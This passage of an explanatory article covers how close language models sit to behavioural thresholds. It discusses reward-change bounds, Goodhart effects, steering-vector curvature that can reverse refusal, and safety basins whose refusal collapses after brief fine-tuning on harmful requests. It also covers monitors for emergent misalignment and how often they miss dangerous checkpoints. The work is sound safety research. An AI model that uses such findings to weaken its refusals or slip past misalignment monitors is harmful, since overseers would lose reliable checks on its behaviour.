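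| Backlog penalty | 3% | No limit |
| Both at once | 2% | 2% |

The tight limits all come from one near-tie. When one item is left in stock, ordering two more is better than ordering none by only $0.85, out of an expected total of about $860. A higher ordering cost and a lower backlog penalty both make waiting more attractive, so together they reverse the choice sooner than either would alone. Developers who test reward weights one at a time can miss this effect, because adjustments that are safe individually might be unsafe together. This may be what happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

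The general margin would be far stricter here. With a gap of $0.85 and a discount factor of 0.9, it guarantees that the policy stays the same only for changes below about 4 cents per period, even though the ordering cost alone can rise by about $1.70 without changing the policy. But the margin covers changes to any reward, while the exact range applies only to the quantity the analyst chose.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, map the safe ranges for all possible rewards. The inequalities for each policy define a convex region of rewards for which it is best, and together these regions fill the space of possible rewards. Their algorithm starts in one region and crosses its borders to find the neighbouring ones. It needs a full description of the environment, and the number of regions is usually much larger than the number of situations times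 the number of actions, so the method is not feasible for a language model.

### What optimising a nearby reward can cost

If a change does alter the policy, a developer will want to know how much reward the new policy could lose. Comparing the numbers in the two rewards is a poor guide. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its numbers greatly but still ranks every policy the same way. The rewards 0.001R and −0.001R look almost identical, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

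Skalse and colleagues therefore standardise the rewards first. One of their methods has three steps.

1. Replace each action's reward with its advantage over a fixed policy, such as acting at random. This removes the effects of shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its overall size to remove scaling.
3. Measure the distance d between the two standardised rewards.

Suppose a developer replaces R₁ with R₂, and R₂ ranks policy B at least as high as policy A. Skalse and colleagues prove that moving from A to B then loses at most

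U × (highest total − lowest total) × d

in expected reward under R₁. Both totals are also under R₁, and U is a constant for the environment. The bound doesn't require either policy to be the best one, so it can apply to partly trained models. They also prove a matching lower bound, which means that two rewards can't be far apart by this measure unless optimising one could do substantial damage by the other.

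They tested the measure on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 situations and four actions. Its correlation with the reward actually lost was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. It worked less well in a simulated control task with continuous movements, where they had to estimate distances from samples. The estimated distance was 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance is zero, and 1.71 between a reward and its exact opposite. Such estimates can be used to rank changes by size, but not to prove that a particular change is harmless.

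*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference between two rewards as an angle. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The team optimised imperfect proxy rewards with increasing pressure in grid worlds and other small environments. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The proxies came from random mixtures of rewards, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

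They explain this geometrically, representing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then fill a flat-faced shape, and optimisation first moves through it in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, both increase. When the path reaches a face, it turns to follow it, and the true reward may start to fall. In an example with two situations and two actions, the final policy jumps to a different corner once the angle between the rewards passes a critical value.

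This suggests a rule for when to stop training if the developer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. Training should stop when its direction is more than 90° − θ from the proxy, because continuing could lower the true reward. If θ is 10°, the limit is 80°. In the team's experiments, this rule always prevented the fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller for small angles, which is encouraging for slight adjustments. But the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed.

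### How much the guarantees cover in practice

The action-gap margin and the exact ranges describe the best policy, which a trained network rarely matches. A reward change that does not change the best policy can still affect how far training gets. In the replicator equation at w = 0.5, a model that initially complies with 1% of borderline requests complies with 50% after 46 units of training. If the developer doubles every score, the best policy is the same, but the model complies with 99% after the same amount of training.

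The action gap is also hard to measure in a language model. Calculating it requires knowing the expected reward after every possible token, assuming the best continuation, for every text the model might be given. The model's token scores can't be used instead, because they don't estimate future reward.

Near-ties between tokens seem common. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero with different processor types, processor counts and batch sizes. These choices change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. In one pair of runs, the most likely next word switched from "know" to "have". In the second run, the probabilities were 46.65% for "have" and 46.64% for "know".

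Differences like this can grow over a long answer. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 hardware and batch settings. The variation disappeared when the model ran with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) concludes that models whose token probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to such numerical differences.

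These are ties in probability, and two equally likely words could still lead to different rewards. But, as Xu argues, coarse grading also makes exact ties in reward common. A single tie in reward makes g zero, so the margin guarantees nothing, even if the tie is between two harmless phrasings.

A developer can partly fix this by comparing kinds of response instead of individual tokens. Suppose a grader scores only finished responses, and the best response that complies with a request scores 0.1 more than the best that refuses. If every score changes by less than 0.05, the best response will still be one that complies, even if many compliant wordings tie. This gives a useful margin for that one request, if the developer can find the best response of each kind.

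Even a reliable bound on lost reward may miss what people care about. In the borderline request, the switch at the tie barely lowers the reward but removes most of the caution score. Applying Skalse and colleagues' bound to caution alone wouldn't help much, because the combined reward isn't close to a reward for caution. Scaling and shaping preserve the policy that earns the most reward even if that policy is bad, so if the original reward favours flattery, a scaled or shaped version will too.

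## Estimating how close a model is to a threshold

Guarantees based on action gaps rarely apply to language models, so a developer planning a small change usually has to estimate how close the model is to a threshold. The table compares three approaches.

| Approach | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | How behaviour responds to tiny changes at the current setting | Thresholds further away |
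| Perturbation tests | How far the model can move in chosen directions before its behaviour changes | Dangerous directions that nobody tried |
| Warning signs | Whether a system recovers more slowly from disturbances or fluctuates more | Switches that don't involve feedback |

### Sensitivity to the steering vector

A rough estimate needs only the current log-odds of a behaviour and the rate at which they rise with steering strength. If the log-odds are −3 and rise by 1.5 per unit of steering strength, they should reach zero after two more units. This assumes a constant slope, which a real network may not have. The second derivative measures how quickly the slope changes.

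Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, calculated second derivatives for steering vectors. They first chose a word that signals the intended behaviour when it opens a response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment or "I" for refusal (as in "I can't help"). The behavioural loss L is minus the logarithm of that word's probability, averaged over prompts. If u is a small change to the steering vector, the loss changes by about

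g·u + ½uᵀHu.

Here g is the gradient, and H is the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the entries of the steering vector. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the most curvature "sharp" and those with the least curvature "flat". They attribute sharp directions to later layers greatly amplifying changes along them, by amounts that vary from prompt to prompt.

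The experiments covered three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), four behaviours and three layers per model, for a total of 36 combinations. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, ranged from 50 to 3,727, with the highest value for sycophancy in Llama.

Azizi and colleagues then took ordinary steering vectors, built from differences between averages, and isolated the part along the 15 sharpest directions. This part held only 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length, but when they steered with it alone, the model favoured the opposite of the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of tests, depending on the condition. They conclude that sharp directions reverse behaviour in all 36 conditions. That seems too strong for about half of them, because random vectors scored 60% to 86% on the same measure in most conditions, and the sharp part scored above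 86% in only 17, including every test of refusal in Qwen and Llama.

The proposed correction is to subtract the sharp part:

v_cleaned = v − Pv,

where P projects a vector onto the sharp directions. If the sharp part holds 5% of the squared length, the cleaned vector is only 2.5% shorter than the original and points in nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.975). Yet it worked better in all 25 tests on longer responses. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vector, which should have strengthened refusal, lowered this to between 36% and 44%, and the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. Removing too much can also do harm. For sycophancy in Llama, removing five directions worked best and removing 25 made the results worse.

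Two nearly identical steering vectors can have opposite effects on refusal. A developer who rebuilds a vector from slightly different examples should test it again, even if it has hardly changed.

The steering Hessian still doesn't measure the distance to a threshold. Azizi and colleagues calculated it at one steering strength, from the first word of responses to 12 prompts, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Curvature also depends on how evenly matched the possible responses already are. If there are only two and steering changes their log-odds at a constant rate b, the curvature is

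b²p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the intended response. This is largest at the threshold, where p is 50%. When the log-odds are −5, the curvature is about 38 times smaller, although each unit of steering still moves the log-odds just as far. Low curvature can therefore mean that steering has little effect, or that the threshold is some distance away. Repeating the calculation at several strengths would help to tell these apart.

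For features from sparse autoencoders, researchers can make a cruder estimate before steering. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, Khan and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.55 between how crowded a feature's neighbourhood was and how much steering it needed, but in Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was only about −0.2. Even where crowding helped rank the features, it predicted almost nothing about the actual strength required, so it is more useful for choosing which features to test first than for setting a safe limit.

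### The safety basin

A perturbation test changes a model until its behaviour changes sharply. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with the weights of four chat models: LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They drew a random direction d, scaled it to match the size of each layer's weights, and tested the model with weights θ + αd. An α of 0.1 changes each layer's weights by a tenth of their size. At each of 20 steps along a direction, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

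All four models stayed about as safe as before up to a certain α, a region Peng and colleagues call a safety basin. Beyond it, safety dropped almost all at once, though the models could still write fluently. General ability instead declined gradually as the weights moved away from their original values.

Before any change to their weights, these models complied with between 0.2% and 2.5% of 520 harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would have shown little difference between them. But their basins differed in width and depth. The team compared the basins by averaging the safety margin over random changes of up to half the size of the weights. LLaMA3 scored highest and Vicuna lowest, and the team reports that models with higher scores stayed safer after fine-tuning.

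The edge of the basin is probably a steep slope. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for safety, mathematics and coding when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but the curves were smooth when they used likelihoods instead. They doubt that the scoring method fully explains the basins, because inside a basin the wording of an answer often changed while the answer stayed correct. Larger models had wider basins, and a model with 0.5 billion parameters showed a smooth curve even when answers were scored as right or wrong.

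### Why random directions can miss a dangerous one

*AsFT* (2025) formally defines a safety basin by the model's behaviour along two random directions. A basin that is wide in those directions can still be narrow in another. Chen and colleagues showed this by searching for the direction that damaged the model fastest. Even the smallest step they tested in that direction destroyed every ability they measured, while random steps of the same length did no harm.

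Random tests miss such directions because a network has so many weights. In a space with n dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves about 1/√n along any particular direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 1/84,000. Testing more random steps hardly helps, because even the best aligned of 1,000 would usually move only three or four times as far along the dangerous direction.

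Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Testing 44 random directions without a failure would be enough to support such a claim, and it may not apply to fine-tuning, which doesn't move the weights at random.

They also prove a bound that covers every direction. Suppose a model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to its weights has an average safety score of p. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance D, the average score with the same noise is at least

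Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. If fine-tuning changed each of 7 billion weights by just 0.0000001, D would be about 0.0084 and the guaranteed score would fall to 7%. The random noise itself moves the weights by a distance of about 250. The bound is valid, but far too weak to clear an ordinary round of fine-tuning.

Actual fine-tuning lies between random and worst-case changes. Chen and colleagues tested weights along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to an official later version and found a basin much like the one for random directions. The basin was narrower along the line to a version trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Along the line to a version trained for ten steps on harmful requests, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained intact, so a developer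 who tested only general ability would have missed the collapse.

### Slower recovery near a fold

A system may show some warning signs before it crosses a threshold that comes from feedback. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte et al., 2009) reviews evidence from ecosystems, the climate and other systems that recovery from small disturbances slows near a fold, where a stable and an unstable resting state meet.

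The slowing follows from the rate of change near a resting state. Suppose x changes at the rate f(x) and rests at x*, so that f(x*) = 0. A small disturbance ε then changes at the rate

dε/dt = f(x* + ε) ≈ f(x*) + f′(x*)ε = λε,

where λ = f′(x*) is the slope of f at the resting state. The disturbance shrinks in proportion to exp(λt) if λ is negative. At a fold the slope is zero, so recovery becomes slower and slower as the fold approaches.

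Fluctuations grow for the same reason. Suppose a random disturbance with variance σ² arrives once per unit of time. Between disturbances, the system's deviation from its resting state shrinks by a factor a = exp(λ). In the long run the variance V must satisfy V = a²V + σ², so

V = σ²/(1 − a²).

As λ approaches zero, a approaches 1 and V grows without limit. Successive deviations also become more alike, because a is the correlation between them.

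In the equation for two drives that suppress each other, λ = r − 3x². In the table, r = 1, caution starts in control, and h, the relative strength of the drive to help, rises towards the threshold at 0.385.

| h | Resting state | λ | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −2.00 | 0.35 | 1.0σ² |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.86 | 0.81 | 1.2σ² |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.19 | 3.7 | 3.2σ² |
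| 0.384 | −0.60 | −0.08 | 8.7 | 6.8σ² |

The resting state hardly moves between the last two rows, but recovery takes more than twice as long. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a tester can measure recovery with disturbances too small to push the system over the threshold. With a language model, a tester could insert a helpful sentence into a cautious response and count the sentences until the model returns to caution.

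### False alarms and missed thresholds

Slower recovery doesn't prove that a jump is coming. *Early warning signals* (2013) describes a model of grazed prey in which variance and correlation both rise although the population changes smoothly. Recovery can also slow without a jump in the equation for two drives. With r = −0.1, λ rises from about −2.0 at h = −0.6 to −0.1 at h = 0, then falls again as h increases further. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* adds that, in physics, critical slowing down is classically a property of continuous phase transitions, so its link to abrupt shifts is looser than the analogy suggests.

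Some jumps give no warning. According to *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), slowing may be weak or absent when noise pushes a system into another state, or when conditions change too fast for the system to follow. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* (2024) tested four warning signals in simulated networks and found none reliable when a sudden large change forced the shift. This is a serious problem for developers, who often change a setting in a single step. Someone who moved h from 0.3 to 0.4 would miss the slow recovery at 0.384. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) finds that even when the change is continuous, faster changes leave less warning time.

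The signals can also wrongly suggest that a switch is getting further away. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems whose variance and correlation fall before a switch, because the basin of attraction around the resting state becomes narrower and steeper. Evidence from outside simulations is mixed. Scheffer and colleagues cite controlled experiments with lasers and neurons that confirmed the slowing, but a 2026 study of beehives is titled *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*.

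A switch at a tie can happen without any of these signs. A greedy policy compares two values and takes the higher one, so it has no resting state that gradually loses stability. Its choices don't fluctuate before the switch, and it has no recovery time to measure. A tester who can read the log-odds may see them approach zero, but that is a direct measurement of the distance to the tie rather than one of these signs.

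Watching a model as it continues to train might show that it is near a tie, because a rare behaviour fades more slowly there. In the replicator equation, a rare behaviour with a reward disadvantage of Δ fades at rate Δ. If something briefly made compliance slightly more common, compliance would take about 12 units of training to fall by half at w = 0.4 and 58 units at w = 0.43. A test of the finished model would not reveal this slowing.

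### Warning signs in neural network training

Researchers have found critical slowing in neural networks, but what they found gives little advance warning. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) trained networks on chorales and found that learning took longer as their width approached a critical value. Developers can only see this by comparing networks of several widths, so it can't warn them during a single run. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) measured how long generated text took to settle into a steady proportion of proper nouns. The slowing appeared at around training step 100, the same stage as the transition.

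*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) describes a different, earlier signal in grokking, the delayed switch from memorising examples to learning a general rule. Xu updated a network on one batch of examples and then another, repeated this in the reverse order, and measured how far apart the two results were. This "commutator defect" is zero if the order makes no difference. It rose before the switch in all 15 runs that grokked on a task with nested brackets, and in 11 of the 12 that grokked on a task of turning commands into actions. Increasing the defect also made grokking happen sooner, which suggests that the defect is not just a by-product of grokking.

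The defect is a poor guide to timing, however. In slow runs it rose when only 3% to 10% of the time to grokking had passed. For the command task, Xu's fitted formula for the lead time is

lead time = 0.149 × (steps to grokking)^1.18.

This gives a lead longer than the run itself for runs over about 39,000 steps, and one of the slowest settings took about 115,000 steps. The networks had at most 1.5 million parameters. Xu's earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), reports that the defect also grows in runs that never generalise, so a rise in the defect doesn't show that a switch is coming.

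In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to a change in drives. They used a model's activations before fine-tuning to build directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. At each checkpoint, they measured how far the model's average activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along these directions, and used this to predict the rate of misaligned answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the actual rate exceeded 6%.

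On three datasets not used for calibration, the best monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. But it rarely gave advance notice. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the model crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. It can therefore detect with little compute that a model has crossed the threshold, but it doesn't measure how close the model is.

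The monitor is also much less reliable under conditions unlike those used to calibrate it. In the main experiments, the team trained small adapters. When the team instead updated all of a model's weights, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that was not part of the calibration, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16% afterward. Recalibration did not make the monitor reliable for models that were misaligned before fine-tuning.

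### Designing a sweep

Since warning signs are unreliable, a developer mostly has to test changed versions of the model directly. The tests should match deployment, including the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation), tools and sampling temperature. Peng and colleagues found that removing a model's default system prompt made it less safe, and that LLaMA2's system prompt made other models safer. Pinto found that thresholds can also shift between chat and agents.

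Peng and colleagues found that many prompts designed to break a specific model became much less effective after small random changes to its weights. A lower success rate for these prompts during a sweep may therefore mean only that an attacker would have to adapt them to the new weights.

The most important direction to test is the planned change. A developer who has already fine-tuned a new version can test blends of the old and new weights, then continue along the same line past the new version. Random directions are a useful baseline, and a deliberate search shows how badly nearby models could behave. For steering, the sharp directions are good candidates for that search.

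A sweep has to go past the planned change to show how much margin remains. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful response are −8 in the old model and −5 in the new one. The rate of harmful responses has risen from 0.03% to 0.7%, which a small test would probably miss. If the log-odds kept rising at the same pace, they would reach zero, the threshold, at about 2.7 times the planned change. Testing up to three times the planned change would show whether the threshold is that far away or much closer.

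The number of prompts limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. If a model refuses all 80 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. Scoring errors can also bias the estimates. Khan and colleagues' keyword classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals, so they probably overestimated the steering needed to induce refusal. But their averages leave out features that never reached the target even at the highest strength tested, which makes the typical strength needed look lower than it was. They also discarded incoherent outputs, which made up about 24% of outputs at one layer.

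During fine-tuning, closely spaced checkpoints serve the same purpose as small steps in a sweep. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five training steps and found that stopping early worked for DeepSeek-V3.1 and also for Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models. A developer can also compare the full output distributions of neighbouring checkpoints or settings, as Arnold and colleagues do, to catch changes that nobody thought to test for.
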